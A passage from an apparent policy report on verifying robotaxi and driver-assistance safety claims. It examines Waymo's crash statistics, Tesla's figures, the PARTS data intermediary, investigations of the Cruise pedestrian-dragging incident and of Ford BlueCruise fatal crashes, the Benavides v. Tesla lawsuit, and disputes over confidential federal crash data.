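Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes (88 of 183) were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo's fleet had 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a much smaller reduction than at intersections. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, so in most of the 88 crashes another driver probably hit the robotaxi from behind. Reading the federal crash narratives would settle which vehicle hit the other.

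An all-time total can also hide a trend, and here it seems to hide an improvement. In an explanation of its statistics, Waymo reports 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the all-time total leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Chance alone would rarely halve a rate based on this many crashes. But the mix of cities also changed, so better software may not be the whole explanation.

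The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists its rate of serious crashes in Atlanta as 100 percent below the human rate, meaning it had none, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would have had none over that distance about 15 percent of the time.

### How much depends on Waymo's choices

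Waymo makes two large upward adjustments to its human benchmark for injury crashes. The first accounts for crashes that people don't report to the police, and the second accounts for its cars spending more time in the busier parts of each city. The second adjustment raised the benchmark by 29 percent when Waymo introduced it in October 2024.

Both adjustments are reasonable. Without either, human drivers would be expected to have about 540 injury crashes over Waymo's miles instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would still be 66 percent fewer. Waymo does not adjust its airbag and serious-injury benchmarks for unreported crashes, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

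Waymo is less careful in its publicity. In September 2026, the company called it "unequivocal" that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That figure comes from subtracting 183 crashes from 1,024 and assuming one injured person per crash. Without the two adjustments, it would be about 360. Because the figure is an estimate that depends on what would have happened with human drivers, "at least" is wrong.

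The count of serious crashes has a different weakness. Waymo requests a police report only when its own federal report gives the worst injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police agree. If the police report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash as unknown. A crash that Waymo reported as a moderate injury but the police recorded as a serious one would not be counted. The total is only three crashes, so three more would reduce the improvement from 95 to 90 percent.

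The human benchmark in the files that Waymo released in 2025 is also getting old. It dates from 2022, while most of Waymo's miles are from 2025 and 2026. If human drivers have become safer since 2022, the benchmark crash rate is too high. Quartz (2026) described the comparison as being with people "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe", which overstates how closely the human and Waymo data match.

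Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars with no one aboard. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and that it has reduced airbag crashes by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, since both reductions are 82 percent. The airbag figure is probably the best single measure in the files, because it doesn't require anyone to be aboard and depends less on judgment about whether a person was hurt.

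Waymo chooses which results to display. In June 2025 it removed the comparison of police-reported crashes from its web page but kept the numbers in the downloadable data. It explained that California's police data miss many crashes without injuries. The explanation is plausible, but this was also the measure on which Waymo had looked least impressive in 2024. Three months later it announced that it would stop comparing its overall crash rate, which includes crashes with only minor damage, with the human rate, because NHTSA's 2025 amendment had made federal reports of minor collisions too inconsistent.

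### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. The studies count claims by other people that led, or seemed likely to lead, to a payment on behalf of the vehicle, and treat the payment as a sign that the vehicle was at least partly responsible. A crash rate, by contrast, counts every crash a vehicle is in, whoever caused it.

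The second study covers 25.3 million driverless miles in the same four cities as Kusano and colleagues. Its human baseline comes from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles, matched to the zip codes where Waymo drives. According to Human Progress, which reprints Waymo's summary, Waymo had nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and two bodily injury claims where they would have had 26, reductions of 88 and 92 percent. Because Waymo's counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 78 to 95 percent for property damage and from about 72 to 99 percent for bodily injury. Both injury claims were still open, so the final count could be lower.

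Robotaxis are newer than most cars on the road, and newer cars have fewer claims, so the researchers also compared the robotaxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo (2024) reports reductions relative to this group of 86 percent in property damage claims and 90 percent in bodily injury claims. Vehicle age evidently explains little of the difference.

The choice of human drivers for comparison may explain more. The researchers' first study also covered 14.4 million miles that trained staff drove manually in Waymo's vehicles to collect data. Those drivers had 0.55 bodily injury claims per million miles, compared with 1.01 for the general population. The difference could be due to chance, but a careful professional in a well-kept car is a harder standard to beat than the average driver.

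Insurance claims don't depend on Waymo's own reporting, but they arrive late, and some people with minor damage never file one. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because neither Swiss Re's claims data nor Waymo's is public. The second study is better described as a joint study, since at least three of its six authors worked at Waymo, which also published it, although Scanlon and colleagues call Swiss Re an independent evaluator.

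### What outside researchers found

The IIHS study is the most thorough outside reanalysis so far, and its results agree with Waymo's even though it used its own crash criteria and human benchmark. IIHS estimated an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure, and a 68 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes, somewhat larger than the 55 percent that Waymo's staff had calculated from the first 7.1 million miles.

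Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) emphasized Austin, the one city where IIHS found a higher rate for Waymo, based on two crashes. Waymo has since reached a total of 21 million miles there, with an injury crash rate 84 percent below the human benchmark. The two studies use different measures, but the early result now looks like chance.

Jang's comparison of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, is consistent with the earlier findings of Kusano and colleagues, who reported especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. When one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, it makes up a smaller share of the total. Jang found smaller shares for single-vehicle crashes and for turns across another vehicle's path.

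The Waymo, IIHS and Jang analyses use different methods, but all start from the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, and IIHS also uses Waymo's mileage. Their agreement is good evidence that Waymo's staff did not distort the results through their choice of method. But the analyses could still agree if a crash report were missing or the mileage were wrong, because the same error would affect every study that used the data.

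*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, an older study by Chen and Shladover (2024), compared crash rates within San Francisco, using miles that Waymo, Cruise and Uber had reported to state regulators. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than Uber's human drivers, and Cruise's had a higher one. The samples, about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, were too small to establish whether either fleet was safer than human drivers. Still, the evidence differed for two companies running driverless taxis in the same city at the same time, so Waymo's record is a poor guide to other companies' safety.

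### Waymo's answer to the charge of bias

Scanlon and colleagues accept that a company's researchers may be biased, through errors of method or their own point of view. They recommend three safeguards: peer review, giving independent researchers the data, and joint studies with credible partners. They also suggest that an outside assessor could check whether an analysis followed good practice.

Peer reviewers can find a mismatched benchmark or an unsupported conclusion, but they rarely see a company's raw logs. Open data is a stronger safeguard, as Lee and Hesse demonstrated, though it covers only the fields the company releases. A joint study can bring in outside evidence, as Swiss Re did with its claims baseline. None of these would show whether Waymo's list of crashes is complete. Waymo calls a missing injury or airbag crash "highly unlikely" because the law requires it to report every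 such crash, its sensors detect even minor contact, and NHTSA can investigate discrepancies. Waymo is probably right, but its argument relies on incentives and equipment, and an auditor could check whether any crashes are missing.

Waymo's staff also want every ADS developer to publish its mileage, whether or not a government requires it, with enough detail about place and time for a fair comparison. When it launched the data hub, Waymo (2024) urged NHTSA to collect mileage in its planned regulation. Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in such a rule because it has the most miles and the best published record, but that isn't an argument against the rule. David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, has said he hopes other companies will follow Waymo's example.

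Until they do, voluntary data will favor the technology, because companies have more reason to publish low crash rates than high ones. Waymo could also stop publishing if its results got worse.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla also publishes safety figures, mostly for Level 2 driver assistance, but outsiders cannot reproduce them. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 listed one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot and a US average of one per 702,000 miles.

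Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. It attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver took over within those five seconds. The federal crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window.

Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Suppose people crash four times as often per mile on city streets as on highways, and a group of drivers uses a driver-assistance system only on highways. If 70 percent of their other driving is in the city, the system would appear to make them about three times safer even if it had no effect on safety.

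In November 2025, Tesla began to address this problem by publishing separate figures for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", its more capable Level 2 system. It reported about 2.9 million miles between major collisions away from highways, compared with a US average of 505,000. This is a better comparison, but city streets still vary a great deal, and drivers may take over where the driving is hardest.

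The national average is also a poor match for Tesla's cars. *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), a study by PARTS, a group of carmakers and NHTSA, suggests how much this could matter. It found 2.17 crashed vehicles per million miles in a sample of SUVs and pickups from model years 2018 to 2023, some with driver-assistance features and some without. The national rate was 3.46. Part of that 37 percent gap may come from flaws in the data, and part from who buys newer vehicles and how they drive. Any feature found mainly in newer cars would look good when compared with the national average.

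It is also unclear what Tesla counts in its US average of one crash per 702,000 miles. Waymo's data hub gives a national rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 530,000 miles, so Tesla's average must cover only some of those crashes. The result depends heavily on which ones, and on whether Tesla counts crashes or crashed vehicles.

An outsider checking Tesla's claim would need a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, as well as mileage by area, road type and system. Tesla publishes neither, and it has also asked NHTSA to withhold the narratives in its crash reports. Even if confirmed, the result would describe the combined performance of a human and a driver-assistance system. When a driver corrects the system's mistake in time, the mile still counts as safe, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same software would perform in an unsupervised Tesla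 robotaxi.

### Pooling data through an intermediary

Competing carmakers are reluctant to share their records with one another, let alone with the public. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), established in 2018, therefore uses the nonprofit research organization MITRE as a data intermediary, a trusted third party that pools companies' data and releases only agreed results. NHTSA is a partner and supplies most of the crash data.

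Nine manufacturers contributed to the 2025 mileage study: Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Stellantis, Subaru and Toyota. Tesla was not among them. They supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, some sent by the cars and some recorded at service visits. MITRE replaced each vehicle identification number with a code, then used the codes to link the mileage to a list of each car's safety equipment and to police-reported crashes in 16 states. The linked data included about 280,000 crashed vehicles with usable mileage.

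The study covers driver assistance, mostly features simpler than a full Level 2 system. Its clearest result is for automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver doesn't react to a vehicle ahead. Cars with the feature ran into the vehicle ahead 0.09 times per million miles, 58 percent lower than the rate of 0.22 for cars without it. Cars with the feature tended to be newer, so the analysts adjusted for model year, calendar year, state and whether the car belonged to a fleet. This reduced the estimate to 50 percent, with an interval of 47 to 53 percent.

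The study found that cars with systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane and steer them back had 13 percent fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. The interval around that estimate ran from a 40 percent reduction to a 25 percent increase, so the mileage data do not show whether the systems helped. One reason may be that many drivers switch lane-keeping systems off, and PARTS knew only which cars had the equipment, not whether it was on.

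The partners also tested quasi-induced exposure, here using how often cars were hit from behind in place of mileage. The method gave a 48 percent reduction for emergency braking, close to the mileage-based result. But cars with emergency braking were hit from behind about 6 percent less often, so this measure is slightly biased even for a feature that acts only in emergencies. That supports Scanlon and colleagues' doubts about using the method for an ADS.

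Auditors can perhaps get useful mileage data cheaply and with little harm to privacy. Even when two odometer readings were two years apart, estimates of the mileage between them were generally off by less than 500 miles. Yearly or quarterly totals for each vehicle would be enough for many kinds of analysis, without any record of individual trips.

PARTS publishes combined results for all the manufacturers, so readers learn that emergency braking works on average but not whose version works best, or whether one carmaker's hardly works at all. The companies cooperate on this condition. They also help to run the partnership, whose board is co-chaired by representatives of NHTSA and Toyota, and any of them can decline to take part. MITRE protects the data well, but PARTS was not meant to audit its members.

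This arrangement would not work well for robotaxis, because there are too few companies for pooling to conceal each one's results. Suppose several operators pooled 110 million miles and 100 injury crashes, and Waymo's public files showed that 100 million of the miles and 70 of the crashes were its own. The pooled rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles, but anyone could subtract Waymo's share and find that the others had 30 crashes in 10 million miles, or 3 per million. If there were only one other operator in the pool, its rate would be public. If Waymo kept its numbers secret, the others would be protected, but the pooled rate would mostly reflect Waymo's. Location can also identify companies, since some operate in only one or two cities.

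Anonymity is also the wrong aim for a robotaxi audit, because a city deciding whether to welcome an operator needs that operator's crash rate, not the industry's. An intermediary could publish each company's crash rate by name and keep confidential only the records that could expose passengers or trade secrets, such as mileage by software version, near misses and requests for remote assistance. Companies would have less reason to volunteer for this arrangement than carmakers had to join PARTS, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

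For PARTS, MITRE found crashes in police records and matched them to the cars instead of relying on carmakers to say which of their vehicles had crashed. This step would be valuable even without the rest of the PARTS method. If robotaxi operators gave an intermediary the identification numbers of every vehicle in their fleets, the intermediary could look for police-reported crashes that are missing from the federal reports. The companies would not have to reveal any telemetry, and the public could check whether the federal reports are complete, which Waymo's open data cannot establish.

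## What investigators and courts found in vehicle records

Matching federal reports to police records can uncover a crash that a company never reported, but not a fact that the company left out of its report. In October 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, reported a San Francisco crash to NHTSA within a day, but omitted what the vehicle did after the first impact, the part that mattered most for judging the ADS. The Cruise case and two others, both involving Level 2 driver assistance, became public in unusual detail because investigators or courts obtained records that companies normally keep private.

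### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its sensors did not detect her there. The software then tried to pull the car out of traffic, and the car dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. Police held the Nissan's driver, who fled, mainly responsible for the crash, but the dragging was a failure of the automated driving system.

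Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, reconstructs what the company had on file by the next morning.

| Time | Record | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | 14-second video | The Nissan throwing the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path, but no dragging |
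| 2:14 a.m. | 45-second video from nine cameras | The whole sequence, including the dragging |
| 2:23 a.m. | Photos and videos from a contractor at the scene | A trail of blood along the car's path |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer's message, based on remote-assistance data | The car had moved again, apparently with the pedestrian underneath |

Nobody at Cruise received notice that the long video was ready until 6:28 a.m. By then, staff were already discussing the dragging at a crisis meeting that more than 100 people attended.

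NHTSA emailed Cruise that morning to ask, among other things, how the car had moved after the impact. According to notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the second movement the "biggest issue candidly." The team decided to play the full video and wait for questions. During the call, an employee's home internet connection kept failing. The part of the video showing the dragging did not play, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

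Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day and then filed its crash report. The form asks for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's narrative left out the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the follow-up report of October 11 also left it out, and Cruise did not correct the omission until November 3. NHTSA had the video during the month that the written reports were wrong, but outsiders normally have only the reports. Teoh and Jang both used such narratives to classify crashes and could not have detected an omission like this one.

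Cruise was more open with some city officials. The San Francisco police, fire department and transportation agency saw the full video on October 3 and, according to Cruise staff, discussed the dragging. Cruise told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Its communications staff kept giving out this statement that day after senior members of the team knew it was false. On October 5, a Forbes reporter who had heard about the dragging from Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, asked to see the video. Cruise chose not to respond, and the next day Forbes published Peskin's account, which appears to have been the first public report of the dragging.

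The California DMV said that the video Cruise played for it on October 3 ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees said they had played the full version. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw. A log of the files sent to each regulator would have shown this, but Cruise had played the video over a shared screen.

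### The penalties and what they brought to light

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless vehicles. The DMV could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission. The other penalties took longer and cost Cruise about $2.1 million in total.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | 2024 | $112,500 settlement |
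| NHTSA | September 26, 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of additional reporting |
| US Attorney's Office in San Francisco | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The first figure comes from Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and the others from the federal authorities.

Besides ordering companies to file reports, NHTSA can inspect and investigate them and require answers to specific questions. It used these powers to require much more from Cruise than a corrected narrative. Under a settlement, Cruise had to report its mileage every 90 days by zip code, separating driverless from supervised driving, along with its software updates, known traffic violations and the safety benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand. Cruise had stopped operating by January 2025, so the settlement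 can have produced few of these reports. In 2026, NHTSA declined to collect this kind of mileage data from the whole industry.

Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add details about the role of the ADS. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Cruise did the review itself, and the order does not give the number of reports Cruise checked, so the four amendments can't be used to calculate an error rate.

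NHTSA opened a separate defect investigation on October 16, 2023, based on two federal crash reports and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. The agency looked much deeper into the company's files, analyzing 2,759 internal reports that Cruise had identified as relevant to how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after a collision. Cruise classed 1,113 of these as conflicts with pedestrians. Only five were collisions, three of them with injuries, and in each the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. An outsider with the federal crash files could have found the collisions but not the other 1,108 conflicts. Those conflicts might show an auditor how often the cars came close to hitting someone.

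Cruise had described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, whereas NHTSA counted three. The company may have been counting only driverless miles, but neither document explains the difference.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the new version would have kept the car still after the October impact. The company could therefore fix the defect once it had examined the car's movement after the impact. A regulator that had accepted the original account would have had no reason to ask about that movement.

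In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's staff had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can pursue the charge if the company breaks the terms.

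These conclusions do not quite contradict each other, because the charge concerned the written report, whereas Cruise presented the law firm's finding as one about the oral briefings of October 3. But anyone who read only the law firm's finding would have formed a much milder view. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, collected more than 205,000 documents, and reported Cruise's failings frankly. However, it did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but described none of General Motors'. The federal investigators could build on the law firm's findings, and Cruise also gave them access to witnesses and some legally privileged documents.

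### Two fatal crashes that Ford did not know about

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Ford took weeks to learn that BlueCruise had been on during two fatal crashes, whereas Cruise knew within hours what its car had done.

On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda on a San Antonio freeway at 74.7 miles per hour, killing the Honda's driver. On March 3, another Mach-E in the same mode hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia at 72.4 miles per hour, in a work zone with a limit of 45, killing two people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

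Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash 32 days after it happened, from the NTSB, which had heard about it from a state police officer who asked whether the agency knew anything about BlueCruise. Ford then reported both crashes to NHTSA, whose reporting deadlines start only when a company learns of a crash.

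NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists the systems in each car that could have recorded or transmitted useful data.

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module, which includes the event data recorder | Last 5 seconds of speed, braking and steering | Same |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds of the driver's gaze, and one photo | Same |
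| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 seconds, including the driving mode and what the sensors detected |
| Continuous driving data sent to Ford | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Driver-attention data sent to Ford | Ended 6 seconds before the crash | Ended 23 seconds before the crash |
| Automatic emergency call | None found | Began 2 seconds after the crash |

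Ford designed its data programs to evaluate BlueCruise, not to detect crashes, and the programs did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The driver-attention program covered only a random sample of cars and sent data only when something changed, such as when the system issued an alert. The emergency-call feature was off by default and had probably never been switched on in the car that crashed in San Antonio. In the Philadelphia crash, the feature placed a call and sent Ford crash data, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was in use.

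Ford seems to have had enough information to identify the Philadelphia crash. One program had recorded hands-free driving 23 seconds beforehand, and another had recorded an emergency call from the same car, but the company had no system for combining the two records. The NTSB counted 2,439 Level 2 crash reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, and 35 from Ford. Tesla learned of the crash through telemetry in 83 percent of its reports, compared with about a quarter of other companies' reports, according to the NTSB's figures.

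Only two of Ford's 35 reports list telemetry as the source. One involved a test of a system still in development, and in the other, according to the narrative, the driver contacted Ford. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many Level 2 crashes. Nobody can estimate the number from these two cases, but Ford has learned of fatal crashes through a hobby forum, so it is unlikely to hear about every crash in which an airbag deploys.

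### What the Ford records revealed

The San Antonio driver told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The driver-monitoring data showed he spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. None of his three glances at the road lasted more than 0.4 seconds. The module still classed him as attentive throughout, because a glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its distraction timer.

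In Philadelphia, the module recorded with high confidence that the driver had looked through the windshield for the whole five seconds. Its single photo showed her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield."

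Both findings show the risk of auditing telemetry without the images or measurements behind it. The driver-attention field contained the software's judgment, which was wrong or at least misleading in both cars. If Ford had given an auditor only those fields for a thousand crashes, the auditor might have concluded that distraction was rare.

The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car also recorded that its sensors had first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. The equivalent module in the San Antonio car saved no data. Ford suggested that the car might have lost power, but police video showed its hazard lights flashing afterward, and the NTSB could not determine why the data was missing.

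The NTSB has no power to fine a company or order a recall. It relies on subpoenas and on its party system, under which it invites organizations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation. Parties contribute technical staff, equipment and data, while the Board decides the probable cause. Ford and the local or state police were parties to both investigations. Ford's technicians extracted and decrypted data from the modules, in one case with a tool that is not commercially available. The NTSB says that without this help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

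The NTSB's reliance on Ford's data is uncomfortable because Ford had an interest in the outcome, but the Board could compare that data with data that police themselves had read from the airbag modules, with scene evidence and with its own tests. A subpoena is less useful when the holder of the records doesn't cooperate. The San Antonio driver had a second phone whose number belonged to a Google internet-calling service. Despite several subpoena requests, Google had supplied no data by the time the NTSB published its findings on March 31, 2026. The Board can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time.

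The Board attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, who had relied too much on the automation. It also found that Ford's driver monitoring was inadequate and that the company's failure to integrate speed control with BlueCruise had contributed to the Philadelphia crash. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. According to KVIA, it also emphasized that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

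The NTSB's two recommendations on data ask NHTSA to write new rules for Level 2 cars. One would require a system that automatically notifies the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. The other would extend the event data recorder rule to cover whether the driver-assistance system was available and engaged, and any alerts or faults. The European Union already requires new cars to record the status of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

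These rules would have made a large difference in both cases, but they would apply only to new cars. The recorder proposal also does not specifically mention data on what the sensors detected. Unless NHTSA added that, an investigator trying to explain why a car failed to brake would still depend on the data the manufacturer had chosen to save.

NHTSA might not act on either of the Board's new recommendations. It had planned to consult on adding automation data to the event data recorder rule but dropped the plan in 2025, and the Board has already classed NHTSA's response on that issue as unacceptable. In 2017, the Board asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with automation systems on. The Board closed that request in 2026 as superseded, but the new recommendations contain nothing about mileage.

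### Benavides v. Tesla

Police and the NTSB could begin investigating the Ford crashes without a lawsuit, but much of the evidence about a fatal Tesla crash in Florida emerged because the victims sued.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot (Level 2) on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

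*Benavides v. Tesla* began in a Florida state court on April 22, 2021, and later moved to federal court. In US civil cases, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other, question witnesses under oath and have experts examine physical evidence. A judge can order a party to comply and penalize one that refuses. Discovery can reach records that a regulator never requested, but if a company says it has no such record, the other side may be unable to prove otherwise.

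The plaintiffs wanted the data the car had saved about the crash, but Tesla said it did not have them. The plaintiffs then hired a specialist in Tesla's software, who recovered data from a chip in the car's Autopilot computer. The data showed that the car had sent Tesla a copy of its crash record shortly after the impact. Tesla later found the copy on its own servers. Its lawyers called the company's handling clumsy but denied that it had deliberately hidden anything.

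The plaintiffs used the recovered data at trial to reconstruct what the car had detected and how it had responded. The manufacturer may have made an honest mistake, since a large company can lose track of one file for years. Either way, a manufacturer's statement that it has no record of a crash gives an auditor only weak evidence that none exists, and the car itself may contain a trace of what it sent.

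Tesla's main defense was that McGee had caused the crash. The company pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and that he was not looking at the road. Tesla said Autopilot had played no part in the crash (Fortune, 2025). McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled separately with the plaintiffs. Judge Beth Bloom rejected much of Tesla's argument in a 70-page ruling before the trial. She held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains.

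In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total compensation. The verdict does not show whether the missing data influenced the punitive damages, because jurors also heard about the system's design, its marketing and other crashes, and did not have to say how much weight they gave each.

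Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award. It argued that the judge should not have let the jury hear about unrelated crashes, and that one driver's recklessness did not justify punitive damages against the company. Judge Bloom refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

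### Why cases cannot replace routine data

Investigators and plaintiffs tend to pursue serious crashes, even if less serious failures are more common. People had died or suffered severe injuries in all three cases, and the Florida plaintiffs had a claim large enough to justify years of legal work. Most crash suits against Tesla end in dismissal or settlement, so the public rarely sees the evidence at trial. Without the October 2023 crash, NHTSA might never have examined Cruise's 1,113 pedestrian conflicts.

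The findings also come late. The NTSB published its conclusions about BlueCruise 25 months after the first crash, and the Florida jury reached its verdict more than six years after Benavides died. Both Fords were running version 1.0 of BlueCruise. By the time a full account of a failure is public, many cars may be running different software, and the account cannot show whether the new version has the same fault.

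A crash investigation also cannot establish a death rate, because that requires the total number of miles driven. The NTSB reconstructed the two BlueCruise crashes in detail, but the number of miles drivers had covered in hands-free mode is missing. Three people died in the two crashes. If drivers had covered 250 million hands-free miles by then, the death rate would match the national average of 1.2 per 100 million miles. If they had covered 50 million, it would be five times the average. Even matching the average would be a poor result, because BlueCruise works hands-free only on highways with dedicated ramps, which are safer per mile than most roads.

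Individual cases are much better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does. One crash showed that a Cruise car could drag a person it had failed to detect, and that the company could leave this out of a federal crash report. It is still unknown how often companies omit facts this important. To find out, an auditor would have to choose crash reports at random, including reports of minor crashes, and compare each one with the vehicle's logs.

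## Disputes over confidential crash data

Comparing crash reports with vehicle logs requires access to what the reports say. Tesla files about 85 percent of the federal crash reports on Level 2 driver assistance, and it asks NHTSA to withhold its account of almost every crash. It did the same with its robotaxi crashes until May 2026.

### Three fields a company can withhold

The federal report form has three boxes marked "CBI", for confidential business information. They cover the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the narrative, which is often the only explanation of what happened. The law firm Jones Day (2021) listed these three when the Standing General Order was new, and Consumer Reports (2026) lists the same three for the current version.

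For every other field, the order warns companies that NHTSA intends to publish what they submit.

According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the monthly public files omit any information that companies claim is confidential, so a field can be withheld before NHTSA has ruled on the claim. Readers see a notice that the narrative "may contain" confidential business information instead of the narrative itself. NHTSA reviews these claims and can reject them.

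The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential Business Information* (2010), usually called 49 CFR Part 512, sets the procedure for formal requests for confidentiality. The company marks the material, explains to NHTSA's chief counsel why it is confidential and for how long, and supplies a public copy with the confidential parts removed. If the chief counsel refuses, the company can ask for reconsideration.

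Tesla also uses this procedure for the much fuller data that NHTSA requests after a crash. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported crashes, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight. NHTSA has this data, but the public doesn't.

### What counts as confidential

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". Disputes over crash reports mostly concern the second category, since an account of a collision, unlike a design or a formula, is rarely a trade secret.

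For decades, courts generally required a likelihood of substantial competitive harm before they would treat information that companies had to submit to the government as confidential. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is required. The Justice Department has since told agencies that an implied assurance can be enough, but that information is normally not confidential if the agency gave clear notice that it would be published.

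The three boxes matter because they give companies some reason to expect NHTSA to keep those fields private. A company would struggle to claim the same for the city or the speed, because NHTSA states in advance in the order that it will publish them.

Since 2016, an agency withholding a record must also reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. Competitive harm is therefore still relevant, although it is no longer part of the definition of "confidential".

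*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA in 2024 for records on vehicles with driver assistance, and a federal judge in Washington ruled on March 25, 2026. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's version and narrative fields but had not justified withholding Tesla's ODD field or information from other manufacturers. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge accepted that releasing the versions and narratives would cause competitive harm.

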